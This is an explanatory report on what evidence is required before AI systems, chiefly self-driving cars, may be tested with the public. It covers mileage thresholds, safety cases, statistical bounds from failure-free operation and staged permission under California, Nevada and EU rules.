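# Evidence required before AI systems may be tested with the public

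## What evidence could be required, and why is it hard to get before a trial?

Before a company tests an unfinished AI system with the public, a regulator or the company itself can ask for evidence that the trial is safe enough to begin. Such trials involve self-driving cars, delivery drones, medical software and chatbots, and the evidence required varies widely. One authority requires a set number of miles, another decides after reading a long written argument, and some ask for nothing. In every case, whoever decides whether to allow a trial mostly lacks the information that the trial would produce.

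### Trials, laboratory tests and deployment

A public trial tests a system in a setting where it can affect people outside the developer's organization. Laboratory testing comes earlier and covers simulation, closed tracks, recorded data and staff acting as users. Deployment is the ordinary use or sale that follows a trial, usually under a separate permission.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether it complies with the Act. Such testing does not count as putting the system on the market if the developer meets the Act's conditions for it. Article 2(8), as reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, exempts research and testing before market release from the Act, except for testing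 in real-world conditions.

Driving rules are more concrete. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines testing as a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees operating a vehicle on public roads to assess, demonstrate and validate what its driving system can do. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. Payment also separates the two, because members of the public may ride in a test vehicle but nobody may charge them for it.

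The difference between a test and a deployment is legal, so the same car with the same software can drive down the same street as a test one week and as a taxi service the next. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had opened its robotaxis to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). Those services are deployments, even though Waymo still learns from them.

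### The circular problem

The best evidence about how a system behaves among the public comes from operating it there, which the developer needs permission to do. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call this a "cyclic dependency". They argue that only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that the uncertainty is too large to justify deployment. They were writing about deployment, but the same problem arises earlier, at the start of a trial. It is less severe there because a trial involves fewer vehicles and usually has someone watching them.

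Private testing may not produce all the evidence a developer needs. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo says that simulation, closed courses and public roads are all necessary, but that public roads yield "some of the most direct measures" of performance. Waymo had an interest in saying so, but engineers elsewhere describe much the same thing. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees valued simulation for running many scenarios, including rare and dangerous ones. They used proving grounds to test real vehicles and sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads to find interactions that the simulation may not contain. A simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route through traffic may be useless for testing how it perceives that traffic,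 because shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. One engineer also reported that a model may behave differently after it is converted to run on the vehicle's own limited computer. Seven of the nine interviewees came through the researchers' existing contacts, so their accounts illustrate how some companies test but may not represent the industry.

Simulations also leave out events that nobody thinks to include. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mutual Benefit* that one of Google's test cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. They point out that no plausible simulation would have included her.

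One oddity of that sort may be harmless, but the number of different oddities is a problem. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who runs 10 billion simulated miles, feeds the simulator with data from 100 million miles of real driving, and checks the results against 10 million miles of road tests. Even if all of this goes well, some kinds of event will each occur only about once in 100 million miles. If they arrive at random, about 37% of these kinds will be missing from the recorded data and about 90% from the road tests. If there are fifty kinds, a fleet will meet one of them every two million miles on average. The developer has done far more testing than most could afford and still does not know how the car will handle these events.

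Driving enough test miles doesn't permanently end the shortage of evidence, because developers update their software, and Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone could afford to repeat a full-scale road campaign for each update. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a calculation that it takes 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as the average US driver.

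### Four kinds of evidence

What an applicant can offer in advance falls into four kinds, and each leaves something out.

The simplest evidence is exposure, meaning the amount of earlier operation in which harm could have occurred, counted in miles, flight hours, patients or conversations. A long record shows that the system works in the conditions it has already encountered, but it shows much less about how the system would perform in others. Koopman and Wagner also warn that a developer can accumulate miles in easy conditions, or change the software partway through the count.

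Internal test results come from simulators, test tracks and question sets. Testers can use these to put the system into dangerous situations on purpose, thousands of times, without hurting anyone. But the results cover only the situations the testers thought of, and only as realistically as the testers could recreate them. None of the practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed reported an established method for telling when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

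Incident history is the record of crashes, injuries, near misses and similar events. Of the four kinds of evidence, it is the closest to what a regulator cares about, but a record of serious harm comes too late to prevent that harm. Safety researchers call such measures lagging indicators. Leading indicators, such as near misses, are more plentiful, but someone still has to establish how they relate to real accidents. California, for example, used to collect a full count of disengagements, the occasions on which a driver or the system switches off self-driving mode during a test. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department stopped because the count "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since it mixed routine and precautionary interventions with real failures. An empty incident history may mean that the system is safe or that it has hardly run.

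A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can cover things that are hard to count, such as how the company maintains its vehicles, trains its remote staff and investigates crashes. The developer must also explain why good results on a track should carry over to a street. The weakness of a safety case is that the applicant writes it. The California DMV asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case rather than for all the evidence, which would be technical and voluminous. A reviewer can therefore check the reasoning more easily than the data. A clear argument also doesn't settle how safe is safe enough. One engineer in Song and colleagues' study already builds such arguments in a formal notation and still finds that question hard to resolve.

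A good safety case normally includes the mileage, the test results and the incidents, along with an argument about what can be concluded from them together.

### Four ways of using the evidence

A regulator can turn any of this into a fixed threshold, which everyone knows in advance and which takes little expertise to check. In California, for example, the maker of an ordinary self-driving car must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads before it applies for deployment. Driving that far can reveal whether a car blunders every few hundred miles, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. US drivers average about one fatality per 100 million miles, which is 2,000 times the required distance. That is presumably one reason the state also requires collision reports and a safety case.

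Case-by-case judgement is more demanding for the regulator because an official or a board must assess each application individually. It suits new technology, where nobody yet knows what numerical threshold would be right, but it requires expert reviewers, and applicants cannot be sure what will satisfy them. The California DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case.

Developers may also certify their own systems. Before a manufacturer first tests vehicles on California's roads, it must have tried them under controlled conditions that simulate the intended roads and weather as closely as practicable, and "reasonably determined" that they are safe to operate there. The manufacturer makes this determination, although the department reviews the wider application. Self-certification leaves the judgement to the people who know the system best, but they also have the most to gain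 from approval.

The remaining option is to require no evidence. Goedicke and colleagues write that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal road safety regulator, explicitly avoided direct policy on self-driving cars and gave the states only cautious advice. A developer may still test carefully when no authority asks for prior evidence, but nobody outside the company can know whether it did.

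California combines three of these approaches in one set of rules, and companies similarly mix approaches when they decide internally whether to move on. Interviewees told Song and colleagues about requirements fixed before a test campaign, mileage targets, and engineers relying on experience when the boundary was unclear. Two interviewees added that time and resources affect how much testing happens.

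### Who bears the risk

The people a trial can hurt differ in what they have agreed to. Some have agreed to take part in the test. The EU AI Act calls a person who participates in real-world testing a "subject", and defines informed consent as the subject's free agreement after learning everything about the test that bears on the decision. Others are paying users. They have chosen the product, but buying a ride or a subscription is a weaker kind of agreement than joining an experiment, particularly if the seller says little about what is still being tested. California keeps the two roles separate by banning fares during testing.

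Bystanders have agreed to nothing. A rider can consent before getting into a test car, as Goedicke and colleagues note, but no company could collect consent from every pedestrian and driver whom the car will pass. They take this problem to the Belmont Report, the statement of principles behind US rules on research with human participants. One of its principles is respect for persons, which normally requires consent. Another, justice, requires a fair division of burdens and benefits, and here the people near the car carry the risk while the company acquires most of the knowledge. (The US rules themselves do not directly govern most self-driving tests, because the federal government does not fund them.)

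Medicine faces the same difficulty when a paramedic tests a new device on an unconscious patient, who cannot give permission. US rules let a review board approve such research case by case, with safeguards that include consulting the community beforehand and publishing the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues argue that a public authority's approval of self-driving tests can similarly serve as a kind of consent on behalf of the community. If they are right, the authority needs prior evidence both to predict accidents and to give informed consent. People may reasonably doubt that a state licensing office represents the people on a particular street, and it is debatable whether bystanders deserve a stricter standard.

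### Staged permission

Granting permission in stages eases this circular problem. Bishop and colleagues call the process "confidence bootstrapping". A limited amount of confidence justifies a limited amount of operation, and if that goes well, it adds enough confidence to justify somewhat more. This is workable because the regulator asks how likely the system is to complete the next period of operation without an accident, rather than asking for proof that it will meet its safety target over its whole life. It is far easier to support a claim that, for example, a given fleet has a 90% chance of no accidents from its self-driving functions over the coming year.

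In aviation, for example, test flights before certification might number around a thousand, but the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). No one could use a thousand flights to make a prediction about 62 million. The paper suggests that authorities at first need confidence only in, say, the first six months of service by a small number of aircraft. Those six months then become part of the evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

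In a smaller, invented example, a company first tests its pavement delivery robot on a closed site, where staff push prams into the robot's path and drop boxes in front of it. After 2,000 kilometres without a collision, the company writes a safety case that relies on those results and on the robot's low weight and walking speed. The city then allows five robots onto six streets, each robot accompanied by an attendant with a stop button. There the robots encounter toddlers, people using white canes, roadworks and teenagers trying to sit on them. After 10,000 kilometres, the city examines every near miss and press of the button. If the attendants rarely had to step in, the city lets the five robots run without them, but only in daylight and on the same six streets. It allows new streets and more robots at a later stage.

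The move to unsupervised streets needs the most care. A clean record from the supervised stage reflects the robot and the attendant together, so it doesn't show how safe the robot would be alone. The city has to ask what would have happened each time the attendant pressed the button if nobody had. California's rules for vehicles include the same step. Mishra (2026) reports that manufacturers must begin with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and can take over, and progress to driverless testing before they apply for commercial deployment.

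Conditions also change at each stage, so evidence from earlier stages counts for somewhat less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving vehicle completes 200 test scenarios in a new setting without failure, and a cautious calculation puts confidence in its safety at 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raises that only to about 0.899. Fleet growth also shortens the time for which a failure-free record can justify confidence. Bishop and colleagues express that limit as an amount of future operation rather than a number of months, so a company that doubles its fleet reaches it in half the time.

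Even when testing is staged, all the evidence from before the robot's first day on a real street comes from somewhere else, and the same is true of any trial. Koopman and Wagner accept small pilots as a way to build confidence, but they insist that someone must first decide, from the available evidence, that the system can be expected to be safe enough at that scale.

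## How much can a record of operation without failures prove?

The simplest evidence a developer can bring to a regulator is a record of operation without failures. Such a record can rule out high failure rates, but it can't show that the rate is zero, because a system that rarely fails can also run for a long time without failing.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails on any one trial, where a trial might be a mile, a flight or a patient. The probability that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the probability that it gets through n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

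(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

When no failures have occurred, statisticians estimate an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials, which they call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications, or who had not yet had a disaster of their own. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 3%.

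95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a record without failures. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. If twenty developers each tested a car with a failure rate just above the bound, on average one would finish without a failure and could make the same claim as the developer of a much safer car.

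For a self-driving car, 50,000 miles without a crash is evidence only that its crash rate is below about one per 16,700 miles, and 500,000 miles lowers that limit to about one per 167,000. Human drivers crash less often than either limit. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), gives a US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 526,000 miles. An estimate that includes unreported crashes is 382 per 100 million miles, or one per 262,000. To show that its car crashes no more often than human drivers, a developer would need about 1.6 million miles without a crash using the first figure, or about 800,000 using the second.

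The comparison only works if both sides count the same crashes. Google's test fleet had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million self-driven miles between 2009 and 2015, but seven were too minor to require a report to the California DMV. Its record was therefore one crash per 118,000 miles if all crashes are counted, or one per 325,000 if only the reportable ones are.

The 50,000 miles that California requires before deployment are also too few to reveal many bad cars. A car with ten times the human rate of reported crashes would still have a 39% chance of driving that far without a reported crash.

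If one failure occurs, the bound becomes the rate at which the chance of having at most one failure is 5%. The 3 in the formula then becomes about 4.74, so one crash in 50,000 miles weakens the bound from one crash per 16,700 miles to about one per 10,500. A second crash weakens it to about one per 7,900. These changes are small because 50,000 miles without a crash had proved so little.

The rule is pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when an assessor combines several bounds, for example by adding up those for five components that have never failed. The bounds can also mislead when used to compare systems. A car with 500,000 failure-free miles has a bound one-tenth that of a car with 50,000, but the difference reflects the amount of testing and may have nothing to do with how safe the cars are.

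### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation treats the trials as independent, like separate rolls of a die. A car that drives the same ten-mile loop 5,000 times has covered 50,000 miles, but the developer learns very little from the last thousand laps that the first thousand had not already shown. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare.

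The system also has to stay the same. If a developer changes the software every 10,000 miles, then strictly only the miles driven by the latest version count as evidence about it, so the bound on its failure rate is one per 3,300 miles however long the project has run. Most updates help, as developers expect, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time.

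Future conditions must also resemble past ones. Bishop and colleagues note, for example, that summer driving is a poor guide to winter driving. They add that this is particularly a problem in small trials, because a single test vehicle cannot sample all the places where the later fleet will drive.

Finally, the record has to be detailed enough to show how a system failed. For example, an emergency monitor that watches a self-driving system and brakes when it detects danger can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. A log may record that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. More detailed records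 take work, because when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

The numbers become much larger when the failure in question is a death. Kalra and Paddock are the source of the 275 million miles without a death that a fleet would need to show that it matches the average US driver. They calculated it from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. (The US rate had risen to about 1.2 by 2024, which reduces the requirement to roughly 250 million miles.)

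That is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for basing their estimates of billions of miles on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion, because the normal distribution is reasonably accurate for 96 deaths.

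Aviation engineers, who had met this problem long before, usually required critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

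A developer could instead extrapolate from how quickly the software improves as engineers remove bugs, but reaching a strict target could still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers found six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug would cause failures less often.

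Systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected test time of only 16 days. A car or an aircraft control system has to respond many times a second, so its developer can't shorten the test this way.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will continue to work. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their way of representing complete ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

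t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after 50,000 miles without a failure, an observer with no other knowledge should give only even odds that the next 50,000 will be free of failures. For the observer to be 95% confident of no failures in the next stage, that stage could be no longer than about 2,600 miles.

According to Bishop and colleagues, Western civil aviation authorities accept evidence that a software system's makers followed good practice, and don't ask for a statistical demonstration that the software is reliable enough. The UK's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production as well as independent checks, including statistical testing.

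### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows more about a car than its mileage. The developer has tested it in simulation and on a track, and may have fitted a simple emergency braking system that engineers can check thoroughly. Bayesian inference is the standard method for combining such knowledge with test results. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior distribution, and the assessor updates them using the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the exact probabilities chosen.

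Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars, and its main example works as follows.

The assessor starts with an engineering goal, here a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or about one death per 9.2 billion miles. The prior confidence, 90% in this example, is the probability, justified before the road test, that the car already meets this goal. The assessor also sets a lower bound on the failure rate, because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. Zhao and colleagues assume no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles.

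Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method uses the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test. If nobody has died, this prior gives a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. Among cars worse than a human driver, one that is only very slightly worse is the hardest for the test to detect.

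The road test has to distinguish between these two cars. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. A clean record must therefore be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely to come from the good car as from the bad one. If ε is the engineering goal and p is the human fatality rate, the number of miles n has to satisfy

((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ = 19/9

The answer is about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the prior confidence is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the clean record has to be 171 times as likely to come from the good car, which takes 476 million miles. The table shows both results and applies the same formula to some other starting points.

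| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is thus close to what a cautious assessor would require if the car had an even chance of meeting the goal.

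Less demanding claims require far fewer miles without a failure. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles in restricted places, such as farms, where the claim might be fewer than one failure per 1,000 miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is below one per 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support that claim.

A death greatly increases the number of miles needed. The worst case is now that a good car is almost perfect, since an almost perfect car is the least likely to have killed anyone. If the assessor allowed a failure rate of zero, one death would rule out the good car entirely in the worst case, and no amount of driving could restore confidence. With the lower bound on the failure rate set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the formula gives about 1.6 billion miles for the claim that previously needed 69 million.

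Zhao and colleagues' own example with one death uses a stricter claim, of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. Their conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles to support it, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. For a fleet that has caused 43 deaths and needs to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles and the ordinary one 6.4 billion. They defend the difference on grounds of public safety, but no regulator could use a requirement of 79 billion miles to decide about a trial.

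The method also never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe a stricter one. The worst-case prior also depends on exactly which quantity the assessor wants to calculate. An assessor who uses the worst-case prior for a bound on the failure rate to calculate the average failure rate will get an answer that is too optimistic.

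### From a clean record to a larger trial

Even 69 million miles is far more than a company can drive before a first trial. But when permission comes in stages, the evidence only has to cover the next stage. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how large that stage can be.

An assessor's prior confidence is the probability that the system has no defect that could cause an accident. If it does have one, the method again assumes the worst kind, which is rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far but common enough to cause an accident soon. A more frequent defect would probably have been noticed already, and a much rarer one will probably go unnoticed throughout the next stage. The table gives the prior confidence an assessor needs to approve a next stage of a given size.

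| Next stage, as a multiple of all past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no accident | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

If a company wants to expand a hundredfold, as in the last row, the assessor must be almost as confident before the earlier operation as after it, so the record adds almost nothing. The record adds much more confidence when the expansion is small, which is the statistical case for increasing exposure gradually.

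In one example, a company has 80% prior confidence in its car and the decision maker wants a 90% chance of no accidents. The next stage can then be three times as large as all past operation. One car drives for a month, and if nothing goes wrong, three cars drive for the next month. Those four car-months without an accident would justify twelve more, and the company puts nine cars on the road in the third month. If it then adds no more cars, its 13 car-months justify another 39, which the nine cars would complete in a little over four months.

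If prior confidence in the system is high enough to justify a next stage with five times as much driving as all the stages before it, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year without failures can run for another five. If the company instead adds cars at a steady rate from the start, a year without failures justifies only about another year and a half, because the growing fleet gets through the same amount of driving sooner.

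Bishop and colleagues think it plausible to be 80% sure that a simple self-driving vehicle in a controlled place, such as a heavy truck in a mine, has no dangerous defects at all. They doubt that anyone could be that sure about a self-driving car on public roads, so for the car they rely on confidence that the accident rate is too low to matter much during a short stage. This works for a small test fleet but becomes less accurate as the mileage grows.

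An accident would also destroy all the confidence the method had built up, and the method has no way to continue after one. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable early on. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 strongly suggests that the system doesn't meet it. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it meets its target, and the regulator will then need a different method.

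### Where the prior confidence comes from

All of these calculations are very sensitive to the prior confidence, which the assessor must justify before the road test. In the fatality example, raising it from 80% to 90% cuts the required distance by 75 million miles, and raising it from 90% to 95% removes the need to drive at all. A developer will find it much easier to argue for another five percentage points than to drive 69 million miles, which would take Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars about three years.

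More data doesn't always make up for an assessor's mistaken initial assumptions. In the example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, more failure-free scenarios from the earlier setting would hardly raise confidence above 0.899. The assessor's initial assumptions largely determine where confidence levels off.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with earlier, similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what fraction of them turned out to have no safety faults after extensive use. The assessor can lower this fraction to allow for doubtful data, and raise it if the new system has also done well in simulation.

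A development method's track record is usually too short to give much confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But success means achieving a very low failure rate, and for a car nobody could confirm that until each of the eight earlier models had driven hundreds of millions of miles. The earlier products also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

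Good engineering practice should increase confidence in a system, but it is hard to say by how much. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that there was little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. Nobody was even recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A safety case doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to convert its argument into a probability. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, called this conversion "very much a research topic".

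Experts have sometimes been far too confident. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the assessment made before operation was wrong.

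Even a modest chance that a safety analysis is wrong can account for most of the risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), the estimated chance of an accident is one in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possible error. Strigini suggests that developers also prepare a weaker backup claim, such as an accident risk of one in 10,000, that would hold even if the main analysis were wrong.

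An assessor who distrusts a developer's 90% figure can also repeat the calculation with 50%. For the fatality claim, this raises the requirement from 69 million miles to 273 million, which no company could drive before a trial. If the next stage is one fifth as large as all past operation, a 50% chance that the system has no dangerous defect is enough for 95% confidence that the stage will pass without an accident.

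## What must a self-driving vehicle show before it is tested without a driver?

The Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) required companies to get a licence before testing self-driving cars on the state's roads. To get one, a company had to prove that its cars had already driven a combined total of at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode.

Driving 10,000 miles was weak evidence of safety. Even without a crash, that distance would only have ruled out crash rates above about one per 3,300 miles, and Nevada did not require the miles to be free of crashes. The more demanding requirements did not specify a number. The company had to show that it had driven enough miles in various kinds of weather, on various types of road, and by day and by night to demonstrate that its cars were safe in those conditions. It also had to demonstrate the technology to officials and convince them that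 the cars could obey the traffic laws everywhere it proposed to test.

Nevada's mileage requirement meant that a new company had to find roads in another state, or a large and varied private site, before it could begin even closely supervised testing in Nevada. Unless the department agreed otherwise, these tests required two trained people in the car, both watching for malfunctions, and one of them had to be able to take full control. The company also had to post a bond or cash deposit of $1 million for up to five cars, rising to $3 million for more than ten. Nevada later dropped the mileage requirement.

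In California, a company must complete a minimum number of test miles before it removes the safety driver, but not before it starts testing with one.

### Testing with a safety driver

California's current rules date from April 28, 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). They introduced minimum mileages and opened the state's roads to large self-driving trucks. California had previously banned autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more (TTNews, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

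The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 sets out what a company must do before its first test on a public road. The company must run trials under controlled conditions that cover each operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. It must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It must also describe its safety case, a written explanation of why the test will be safe.

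At this stage the main protection is the person in the driver's seat, and California checks that person's record. A safety driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash, and must not have been convicted of drunk driving in the past ten years. The company must teach its drivers to recover from hazardous situations and match their experience to the maturity of the system, so that a new driver does not supervise a crude prototype.

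The department tells the company within ten business days whether the application is complete. It then reviews the substance, for which it has set no deadline. Before refusing a permit, it gives the company a chance to correct any deficiencies.

### What the safety case has to contain

In California, a safety case has to show that the company's engineering has ensured that the driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The state attaches no number to that phrase. The company has to cover five areas:

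- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a component fails
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, such as a camera blinded by low sun
- AI safety, which concerns risks peculiar to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, which concerns the people and procedures that keep the fleet running.

Within these areas, the department lists 14 elements that the description must include. Some are about the vehicle, such as how the company installed the driving system in an existing car and whether that affected the car's original safety features. Others are about the company, such as how it tracks damage and repairs, investigates crashes, and rehearses its response to them. The company must also describe its safety management system, the processes it uses to find and control risks, and give examples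 of incidents the system detected and how the company responded.

Four elements of the safety case apply only when the company wants to test without a driver or deploy: the operational design domain, remote operations, interactions with police and firefighters, and misuse by passengers. For remote operations, the company must state the average and maximum delay in the connection between the car and the person assisting it, and how it tested that the service still works with those delays. The delay is one of the few measurements California requires in the safety case, but the state sets no limit on it.

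The California DMV doesn't prescribe an engineering standard either. In its Final Statement of Reasons, it says that no single overarching standard exists for automated driving, so companies must state which standards and methods they used. It also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because companies keep revising the case for as long as they operate the system. This flexibility seems sensible for a new technology, but it leaves a great deal to the reviewers' judgment. Two companies could submit safety cases based on different standards and different ideas of acceptable risk, and the department would have to judge without a common measure whether each was good enough.

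### Testing and deployment without a driver

The mileage thresholds apply from the next stage on. The table combines the figures from Article 3.7 with those in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8, which covers deployment. It shows the route for a vehicle that will eventually operate with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Type of vehicle | Miles with a safety driver before driverless testing | Miles of driverless testing before deployment | Further miles before certain changes to a permit |
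|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car or van | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (top speed above 20 and up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000, including 100,000 in California | 500,000, including 100,000 in California | 250,000, including 50,000 in California |

An ordinary car must therefore cover 100,000 miles across the two stages before it can be deployed as a driverless taxi, and a heavy truck must cover a million miles before it can be deployed to carry freight without a driver. If a car drives itself but needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over when asked, its maker can skip the second stage and deploy it after 50,000 miles with a safety driver.

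An established company can manage these distances. Ten cars each driving 100 autonomous miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days, and ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would cover 500,000 miles in 100 days.

A company must drive the miles on public roads "throughout the operational design domain", so a car intended for both suburbs and city centres can't qualify by driving only in suburbs. But California doesn't specify how to divide the miles between them, so a company could do most of its driving on the easier roads. The wording is stricter for trucks, whose safety-driver miles must also include all the conditions in which they will operate without a driver.

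Along with the mileage, the company submits a year of data on what went wrong, including the crash reports it sent to federal regulators, episodes of hard braking, and failures that prevented the system from driving reliably, with a full description of their causes. If a safety driver takes over because of such a failure, the company must report it even if a simulation later suggests that no crash would have followed. These reports partly show how the car would have behaved without the safety driver, which can't be learned from a clean supervised record alone.

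California sets no maximum number of crashes or failures, so officials must judge whether a particular record is good enough. The company can count miles from any time before the application, but it has to include crashes and failures only from the preceding year. A company that took three years to cover 50,000 miles could count all of those miles but report crashes from only the last year. The department should already have the earlier crash reports, since it collects them as crashes happen, but its reviewers would have to look them up.

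The rest of the application covers jobs that the safety driver used to do, such as speaking to police officers, moving the car out of the way of a fire engine and exchanging details after a collision. Since July 2026, companies applying to test driverless cars have had to certify that emergency services can reach their remote staff by telephone within 30 seconds. Companies must also be able to direct their fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request. They have to write a plan for police and firefighters that explains how to approach the car, disconnect its power and tow it. They must also tell local authorities where, when and with how many vehicles they will test, although California does not require the authorities' consent.

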